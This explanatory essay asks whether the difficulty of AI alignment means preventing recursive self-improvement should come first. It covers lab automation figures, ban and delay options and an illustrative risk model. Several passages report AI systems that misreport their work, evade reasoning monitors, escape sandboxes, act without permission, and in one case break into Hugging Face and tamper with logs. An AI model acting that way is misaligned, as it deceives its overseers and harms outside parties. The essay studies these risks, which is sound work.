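# Does the difficulty of AI alignment mean researchers should put preventing recursive self-improvement first?

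## What is recursive self-improvement, and how far has it gone?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, while people contribute less and less. The idea dates from the 1960s and was theoretical for a long time. In 2026, two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI systems.

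Recursive self-improvement worries people mainly because alignment is unsolved. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check it. OpenAI conceded in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems (Fortune, 2026). Some people who think alignment is very hard conclude that preventing recursive self-improvement matters more than any other work, including alignment research. Others hope that AI systems able to do research will find the missing alignment methods.

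The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at intellectual work could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Conitzer 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). He called such a machine an "ultraintelligent machine", but the usual term today is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every mental task.

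In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define "intelligence explosion" somewhat more exactly, as a sharp, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on the software-driven kind, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. A developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require new production lines and often take years.

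A self-improvement loop would not necessarily lead to an explosion. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, allows that the loop might fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI of a familiar kind. Progress could also speed up a great deal before the loop closes, because AI systems can help researchers before they can replace them. Whether a closed loop would accelerate is also disputed.

### From coding tool to closed loop

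Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, broadly into engineering and research. Engineers write code, keep the computers running and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. AI was first used mostly for engineering, as a coding tool. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their editors. Later, agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, wrote and edited whole files. People still decided what the code was for and how to approach it.

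AI now also does whole tasks for which a person supplies the goal and the AI finds the method. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected the work to take two to three days. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size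 of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would go 52 times faster.

In a further stage, AI systems would run the research and people would approve the steps. That requires judgment about which problems deserve attention and which results to trust, and Anthropic says large gaps remain. To measure the gap, its staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.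 The models have improved, but the test does not show that they match researchers.

The final stage of recursive self-improvement would require no people. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describing a future in which each version of Claude builds the next "without human involvement". Progress would then depend on computing power and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods.

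In a small experiment, Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so from a single prompt and, when he asked for improvements, tried a range of them, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the one that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The experiment shows that AI systems can already build AI systems, but it provides little evidence about whether they can take the harder step that recursive self-improvement requires and build better ones.

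Where recursive self-improvement begins in this sequence depends on how it is defined. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, that had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members soon found that they had to define the term. If it includes a much faster process in which people still do some steps, recursive self-improvement is already under way. But if people must do nothing at all, a company could stay outside the definition indefinitely by having someone supply new hardware or click "approve".

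Conitzer doubts that such approval would mean much. He compares it to a bail decision in which an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Even experienced judges tend to defer to such programs, simple as they are, and an engineer would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman system's case for an even more capable successor. The volume of work also makes human review difficult. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Automated monitors check all of their actions and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person. This is security monitoring, which is a different job from approving research plans, but a company that ran its research this way would also have far more to review than people could handle.

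The companies also use the term differently. Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes a statement in which OpenAI saw "early signs" of it in today's systems. Both can be right, because OpenAI uses the term for a tendency and Anthropic uses it for a finished loop.

### Where the laboratories say they stand

Anthropic's best-known figure is that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines put into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. A share of lines doesn't measure how hard or important each line was. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer now merges eight times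 as much code per day as in 2024, but it says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

A newer measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, covers research as well as engineering. It uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research institute Epoch AI also lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and development.

| Level | Name | Division of labour |
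|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; people drive and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; people make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; people supervise, correct and approve |
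| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude carried out most of a task somebody had given it, not that it set the direction of the research. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, but no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 5, an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution with nobody involved.

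The ratings are also rough. Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective". Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models make the ratings, as it notes in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

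On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and have to step in when the work goes wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that they cannot complete some tasks at all. GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

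None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law, and this explains much of the gap between the two. If AI made four-fifths of the work instantaneous and left the rest as slow as before, the whole would go only five times faster. Anthropic already has this kind of bottleneck, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a company whose employees worked five times faster would not necessarily make progress five times faster. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore treats the speed of research labour and the speed of progress as separate quantities.

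Anthropic's estimates show that AI can increase individual output much more than it speeds up overall progress. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. But the company estimated that AI was still far from doubling its overall rate of progress, which would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

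Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes that estimate but disputes how it converts faster labour into faster progress. Its author guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough to double progress. If so, a true fourfold gain would have put Anthropic close to a doubled pace already. More likely, employees overrate the help they get. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that software developers can overestimate their own gains. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

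All of this evidence comes from companies with products to sell and, in some cases, regulators to persuade, and outsiders have had limited means of checking it. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey in the report offered little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

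### What "prevention" and "priority" mean

People who want to prevent recursive self-improvement may mean a ban, a cap or a delay. A ban indefinitely forbids developers from letting AI systems build their successors. A cap allows automated research within limits. For instance, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. A delay postpones letting AI systems build their successors, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause.

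"Pacing", a common term in 2026, means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. It can take the form of a cap or contribute to a delay. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional version in which policymakers would set thresholds for the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift resources from that activity to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

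A ban fails if even one developer closes the loop in secret, whereas a two-year delay succeeds if people use the time well, even if the loop closes the day after it ends. Because the boundary of recursive self-improvement is blurred, a rule's effect also depends on where it sets the limit. A rule against level 5 on Epoch AI's scale would stop nothing that Anthropic reports doing today, while a rule against level 4 would cover about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

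Prevention is an *instrumental* priority if it should come first because other aims depend on it. Stopping a haemorrhage does not cure a tumour, but a surgeon does it first because the patient must be alive to be treated. Similarly, a researcher who hopes for aligned superintelligence one day can put prevention first because alignment research takes time, and an early closed loop might not leave enough. This reason for putting prevention first fails if alignment research would gain little from the extra time, or if the researcher's efforts would not delay such a loop.

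## Does hard alignment make prevention the first priority?

Written out in steps, the argument for putting prevention first runs like this:

1. Alignment needs more time than is left before AI systems can build their successors without people.
2. Once they can, progress will use up the remaining time quickly, and nobody will be able to reverse a serious alignment error.
3. People can prevent this to some degree, by a ban, a cap or a delay.
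4. At the margin, no other effort does more to avoid a catastrophe.
5. So prevention comes first.

Only the first premise is directly about how hard alignment is. The second is about speed and reversibility. If AI improved slowly and people could correct their mistakes, researchers could spend decades on trial and error even if the problem were very hard. The third is about politics and technology. The fourth compares what a little extra effort ("at the margin") would achieve in different places. Difficulty reduces what extra alignment research would achieve, but it does not make governments or companies easier to persuade. Someone can therefore think alignment is nearly hopeless in the time available and still reject the conclusion, because they think a ban or a delay is even less likely to succeed.

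Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold the strongest version of the view that alignment is hard. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. If they are right, more careful companies and stricter regulators would not help much, because nobody knows what a careful developer should do.

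Other MIRI researchers have based a policy proposal on this claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. An automated training process sets the billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine an AI system's behaviour, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal. Developers also still fail at problems that should be easier. Users can get forbidden answers by wording their requests in certain ways, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Far harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

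The same researchers expect self-improvement to shorten the time available. They cite independent experts whose median dates for when AI research will be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033, and they think substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. The agreement they propose would therefore halt progress before anyone builds a system able to automate AI research. They say the "only acceptable solution" is to prevent superintelligence until people have dealt with the catastrophic risks.

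Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and do not try to prove that alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares think. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Relying on a 10% risk makes their argument easier to accept, since many AI researchers put the risk at around that level. But it also weakens the claim that prevention does more than any other effort. If alignment will probably succeed anyway, further research might remove much of the remaining risk, and prevention would not obviously come first.

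### How hard is "hard"?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be and what the company would do in each.

In optimistic scenarios, alignment needs little more than existing methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers or having it criticise its own answers against written principles. The main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in power between countries, and Anthropic might turn its efforts to helping policymakers. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can avert it. The developer's job is to identify the risks and to find and share safe ways to train powerful systems. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers must not build one. Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods do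 not work and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous development.

Anthropic also describes a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world would put its efforts into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. The argument for prevention fits this scenario best, because alignment is solvable but not soon enough, and a delay would give researchers time to solve it. In a fully pessimistic scenario, a delay would only postpone the disaster, so the sensible measure is a ban.

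Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. It concludes that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it continued projects without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. The model had improved in one respect, giving up less easily when a task became difficult. OpenAI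 had to choose between persistence and keeping the model within its limits. The same trade-off would presumably arise with automated researchers, which must keep working for days when experiments fail.

The episode can support either side. OpenAI's tests found the problem, and the company gave up a product launch over it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed nearly two months later. But the replacement was not clearly better aligned than earlier models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released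 that the company rates as meeting its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Capability at AI research therefore rose noticeably from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while alignment stayed roughly level.

Anthropic has more encouraging results. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate an AI system. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. It used the rating "very low" until August. Anthropic's *System Card*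 (2026) for the 5.1 models explains that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

OpenAI reported an even sharper improvement in *GPT-6 Astra*. In its test using difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Evidently, a fault that a developer has trained out of a model in one setting can still appear in another.

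These results are evidence that alignment methods achieve something, but much weaker evidence about whether the methods will work on superintelligence. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its low rating partly on the claim that its current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Recursive self-improvement would produce that kind of change. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less informative. The evidence is therefore compatible with both an intermediate and a near-pessimistic scenario.

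### Research against delay: an illustration

A simple model can show how the difficulty of alignment affects the choice between research and prevention. Its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose that three years remain before the loop closes, and that alignment succeeds if researchers finish the necessary work by then. Nobody knows how many years the work will take at the present pace. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve, is a convenient way to represent this uncertainty because it allows for the work taking several times longer than expected. With a spread (sigma) of 1, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true number is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If the median is 10 years, that range is about 4 to 27 years.

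The chance of success is then

P = Φ(ln(T/m))

where T is the number of years available, m is the median number needed and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a median of 10 years and 3 years available, ln(3/10) is −1.20 and the chance of success is 11%. A ten-year delay raises T to 13, ln(13/10) is 0.26, and the chance rises to 60%, a gain of 49 percentage points. If researchers instead work 30% faster, they fit 3.9 years of work into the three years they have. The chance of success is then 17%, a gain of 6 points.

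Now suppose that a group of people could put the same effort into either project. The research project would certainly deliver the 30% speed-up, whereas the prevention project might fail. Prevention is the better choice if its chance of securing the delay is more than 6 in 49, or about 12%. The same calculation for an easier and a harder problem gives these results:

| Median years of research needed | Chance of success with 3 years | Gain from a ten-year delay | Gain from 30% faster research | Prevention wins if its chance of securing the delay exceeds |
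|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 13 points | 5 points | 38% |
| 10 | 11% | 49 points | 6 points | 12% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2 points | 0.04 points | 2% |

A single researcher has far less than a 12% chance of securing a ten-year delay, and also couldn't speed up the whole field by 30%. If both figures shrink in proportion, the comparison stays roughly the same.

As the argument claims, the harder alignment is, the smaller the chance of success prevention needs to be a better choice than research. A speed-up only makes the remaining three years as productive as 3.9. If the problem is hard enough, 3.9 years of work are about as useless as three, while a delay still adds ten years.

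The short time available matters as much as the difficulty. If ten years remained instead of three, a problem with a median solution time of ten years would already have an even chance of being solved in time. A ten-year delay would add 26 percentage points to that chance and faster research would add 10, so prevention would need about a 40% chance of success to match the faster research. People who agree about how hard alignment is can therefore disagree about priorities if they expect the self-improvement loop to close at different times.

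A fixed delay of ten years, however, helps most when alignment is moderately hard. The benefit peaks at about 54 percentage points, when the median time needed is a little over 6 years. If alignment needs only about a year of work, researchers will probably finish without a delay. If it needs about a century, ten more years still leave a 98% chance of failure, and raising the chance of success to one half would take a delay of 97 years.

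People who think alignment is extremely hard therefore have little reason to ask for a ten-year pause. Their view supports a ban that would end only when researchers could show that they had solved alignment. Scher and colleagues propose such a ban, under an agreement that would last as long as necessary, potentially for decades.

With a median of one year, the model gives a 14% chance of failure, close to the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. Prevention then needs about a 38% chance of success to beat research. Treating extinction as uniquely terrible does not lower that threshold, because it raises the value of research and prevention by the same factor. A risk of that size is a good reason to do a great deal about AI safety, but not necessarily to put prevention ahead of research.

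The result also changes if the delay is short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the pause postponed the closed loop by six months, the chance of success for the ten-year problem would rise by about 3 points. The faster research would raise it by 6 points, so research would be the better choice even if the pause were certain to happen.

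The answer also depends on how much it would cost to speed up alignment research. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, an online essay from 2021, assumes that Yudkowsky's pessimism is right and looks for a solution. It makes two guesses, that the world spent $100 million a year on alignment research and that progress grows with the square root of spending. Spending $2 billion a year, twenty times as much, would then multiply progress by about 4.5 and fit 22 years of work into five. In the model above, the same increase would fit more than 13 years of work into three, which is about as good as the ten-year delay. Speeding up research by 30% would take 69% more money.

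These figures deserve little trust, because the author admitted to making them up and has since disowned the essay, which predates ChatGPT. The square-root rule also assumes that capable people are still available to hire, and that many people working in parallel can replace a few people working for longer. Some research is hard to divide this way, because researchers cannot plan one experiment until they know the result of another. But the calculation shows that the case for prevention depends on research being hard to speed up. If money could make research more than four times as fast, even a very difficult alignment problem would not settle the question in favour of prevention.

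The essay recommends spending more on research and slowing AI development. It suggests persuading OpenAI, tightening American export controls, convincing leading researchers not to deploy misaligned systems, using public opinion, and having the United States put diplomatic, economic and even military pressure on those who break research norms. A commenter objected that restricting chip supplies would push developers towards more efficient methods and convince rivals that general AI was within reach. The model excludes such effects by assuming that a failed attempt at prevention does no harm.

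### Research and delay need each other

The model's most serious fault is that it treats research and delay as alternatives. A delay in which nobody does alignment research gains nothing. Research may also be worth more if there is a delay, depending on how hard the problem is. If the ten-year delay happens and researchers also work 30% faster throughout, the speed-up adds 10 points for the ten-year problem, compared with 6 without the delay. For the hundred-year problem, it adds 1.7 points instead of 0.04. The speed-up becomes less useful only for the one-year problem, where it adds 0.3 points instead of 5 because the delay has already made success almost certain.

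So if alignment is hard, good prospects for a delay are a reason to do more alignment research. Putting prevention first can therefore mean at most that it is the best use of one additional researcher's time, not that all researchers should work on it.

Alignment research can also make a delay more likely. Anthropic distinguishes between finding better ways to make AI systems safe and finding better ways to tell how safe they are. In a pessimistic scenario, failed safety methods would be a key sign that the problem is insoluble, and the tests would make it possible to convince other people. The futility essay makes a similar point. If current alignment efforts are doomed, people outside the field must be able to check the reasoning, because the measures that follow would require significant sacrifices. Someone who convincingly shows that a safety method fails is therefore both doing alignment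 research and helping prevention.

The extra years might also be worth less than ordinary ones, because a halt on capabilities would leave researchers studying the models they already had. Anthropic argues that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods can only work on large models. If ten such years were worth three ordinary ones, the delay would add 19 points to the chance of solving the ten-year problem instead of 49, and prevention would need about a 31% chance of success. Somebody who thinks alignment needs new theory more than experiments on stronger models would discount the extra years less, or not at all.

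The model's other omissions don't all favor the same conclusion. It leaves out the harms of waiting. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves, which could make the last few months before recursive self-improvement begins more productive than several years of research now. Finally, it assumes that developers will use a solution once researchers have found one, although a company in a race might not.

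### Should researchers assume that alignment is easy?

Some people accept that alignment may be very hard but conclude that researchers should work as if it were fairly easy. They reason that if alignment is very hard, everyone is doomed whatever anyone does, so effort can make a difference only if it is fairly easy.

Part of this is sound. People choosing where to put their effort should multiply each case's probability by how much they could improve the outcome in it, so a case in which nothing helps should not affect the choice, however likely it is.

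But the objection assumes that nothing helps if alignment is hard. In the model, that is nearly true of research but much less true of delay. Suppose a pessimist gives an 80% chance to the hundred-year problem and 10% each to the ten-year and one-year problems. On average, 30% faster research would raise the chance of success by 1.1 percentage points, and about 97% of that gain comes from the two easier problems. A pessimist who does alignment research should therefore choose projects that would help if the problem turns out to be manageable. The ten-year delay would raise the chance of success by 7.8 points on average. More than half of that gain comes from the ten-year problem, which is not easy but which researchers could probably solve with more time.

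The claim that everyone is doomed if alignment is hard also requires great confidence about how long the research will take. One reader of the futility essay pointed out that problems always look impossible before anyone knows how to solve them, and that people have so far tried very little. A pessimist could allow for this by keeping the median at 100 years and doubling the spread to 2. The ten-year delay then adds 11 points instead of 2, and the faster research adds 1.3 instead of 0.04. So even someone who thinks alignment will probably take a century has reason to act if they are properly uncertain about that estimate.

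Working as if alignment were easy can also do damage if it is hard. A researcher who believes that existing methods will suffice has less reason to worry about helping to build stronger models. Suppose the closed loop is three years away, and such work makes alignment research 30% faster but brings the loop forward by a year. Researchers would then get 2.6 years' worth of work done before the loop closes, rather than the three years' worth they would have done otherwise.

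The objection is much stronger for someone who cannot influence a delay. If they can only choose between research projects, the cases in which research fails regardless should not affect their choice. They can still say publicly that they think alignment is probably hard. If every pessimist worked and talked as if alignment were easy, policymakers would misjudge what researchers believe.

### Would solving alignment be enough?

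A different objection is that the argument for prevention does not depend on alignment being difficult. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, makes this case even though it holds that people probably can solve alignment, at least in the sense of making AI systems follow their controllers' orders. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can.

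According to the essay, the first AGIs will probably follow orders, because the people in charge of AGI projects like power and because obedience is easier to instill than good values. Someone could then use an AGI to stop everyone else from building one, which AI safety researchers call a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly slowly, though, a pivotal act would require something like sabotaging rival projects and monitoring the world for new ones, which could fail or escalate to nuclear war. If nobody dares to try, more and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later one of these people will order an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever attacks first will probably win.

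The author compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others even though all would be better off cooperating. In this version, the number of players keeps growing and they play only once. The essay's discussion adds that the worst people have an advantage because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

A commenter found a tension in this reasoning. The first attacker can win and keep control only if a pivotal act is feasible, since an attack that stopped all rivals would be one. The author replied that the same capabilities would serve for either an attack or a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people might not use them in time. This answers the objection, but it makes the danger depend on how the first people to control AGI behave. The author later concluded that these people would probably attempt a pivotal act before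 fully self-improving AGI spread, even at considerable risk.

The argument also depends on attack being easier than defence. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and deterrence and non-proliferation agreements have so far prevented a nuclear war. The author thinks a handful of government-controlled superintelligences might coexist in a similar way, though not indefinitely unless they found new ways to coordinate. A coalition of AGI owners could also watch for secret projects, but that might end privacy.

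If the essay is right, somebody has to restrict recursive self-improvement even if alignment succeeds, but that doesn't mean the restriction must come before alignment. The author hopes that the first people to control an AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, share the benefits widely and use their AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. This plan requires an AGI that reliably follows orders, so for someone who finds it credible, solving alignment is a step towards prevention and the essay is a reason to work on alignment first.

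*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* goes further into what could go wrong after alignment succeeds. It starts from an interview with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who fears a totalitarian world government as well as misaligned AI. An AGI that follows orders could keep a dictator in power for as long as the AGI lasts. The essay considers three ways to survive, which are to put an obedient AGI into trustworthy hands, build an autonomous AGI with good values, or persuade everybody who could build AGI not to. It argues that trustworthy hands offer the best odds and that a shutdown probably wouldn't work, because most people would rather take a small chance of survival for themselves and their families than improve the odds for distant generations, and a delay might let China or Russia build AGI first.

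Scher and colleagues are much more favourable to a halt, but they also think the case for one extends beyond alignment. A halt would reduce the risks of mass unemployment, wars that AI might provoke and misuse of powerful systems by criminals or terrorists, so people who do not worry about misalignment could still support it.

The conclusion that prevention should come first therefore does not require alignment to be hard, but the difficulty of alignment affects what kind of prevention makes sense. If the main danger is misalignment, a delay can end once researchers have solved the problem and developers have adopted the solution. If the danger is that aligned systems will fall into the wrong hands, the delay has to last until governments have settled who may run such systems and how to stop everyone else. In that second case, prevention also competes with work such as designing institutions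 to control AGI, so comparing delay with alignment research is no longer enough to decide what should come first.

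## Does recursive self-improvement make alignment harder?

The argument for prevention assumes that once AI systems can build their successors without people, progress will be fast and nobody will be able to reverse a serious alignment error. Superintelligence might be hard to align however it is built, so recursive self-improvement strengthens the argument only if it adds difficulties. Researchers have described four: developers would have less time for each gain in capability, people would lose the chance and the skill to spot faults, a misaligned system could shape its successors, and safety work that depends on slow tests would fall behind.

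### Less time and fewer warnings

Frontier models now usually come out months apart, and developers learn about each model's faults while people use it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University warns that recursive self-improvement could make each new model a larger advance over the last. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before it faced very powerful ones.

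Recursive self-improvement could make alignment harder if safety work speeds up less than everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives reasons why it might. People do not think or learn faster when technology advances faster, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. The paper imagines the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

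This is an analogy, and a political crisis is not much like alignment research. The closest evidence from AI companies is that Anthropic's staff already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Competition could further shorten the time for testing. Ord expects the loop to widen the gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind. Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which gives its rivals a reason to threaten or attack first. A developer in such a race would find it hard to justify spending an extra six months on tests.

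### Weaker oversight

People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice problems, and in time they may lose the expertise to recognise them. This loss is still a prediction, because people at the leading companies continue to direct the work. There is more evidence that developers can lose track of what their systems are doing.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on roughly 1,200 internal agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated with one another, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were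 probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

The agents were not building a successor, so the incident is not an example of recursive self-improvement. METR (August 2026) judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, which is far from an attempt to seize power. But like these agents, automated researchers would work in large numbers and pursue measurable results, and if they cheated to improve their scores, they could corrupt the research. The July attack also had an outside victim who noticed it, whereas a falsified experiment inside a company might have no outside victim to notice it.

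Developers could use other AI systems as overseers, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. They also cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that recent models have become harder to oversee.

### Faults that pass to the next system

An AI system that writes its successor's training data, or designs the tests the successor must pass, has some influence over what the successor will be like. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of later ones, and Ord worries that a single misaligned system could corrupt all later ones. Neither paper reports a case of this. The attempted tampering in July shows that agents sometimes try to conceal their actions, but giving a new model a particular hidden goal is probably much harder.

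A fault could also arise unintentionally. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes a well-known example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Researchers trained an AI in a virtual world where it needed keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless. It had learned the goal of collecting keys, which had coincided with the intended goal during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen whenever someone trains a new system.

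If each new generation has a 95% chance of keeping the intended goals and nobody corrects failures, the chance that the goals survive is about 60% after ten generations and 36% after twenty. The 95% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each generation's chance is independent of the others. When people lead development, they can stop after a bad generation and repair it, but in a closed loop, the system that inspects the new model may have the same fault.

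### Tests that take time

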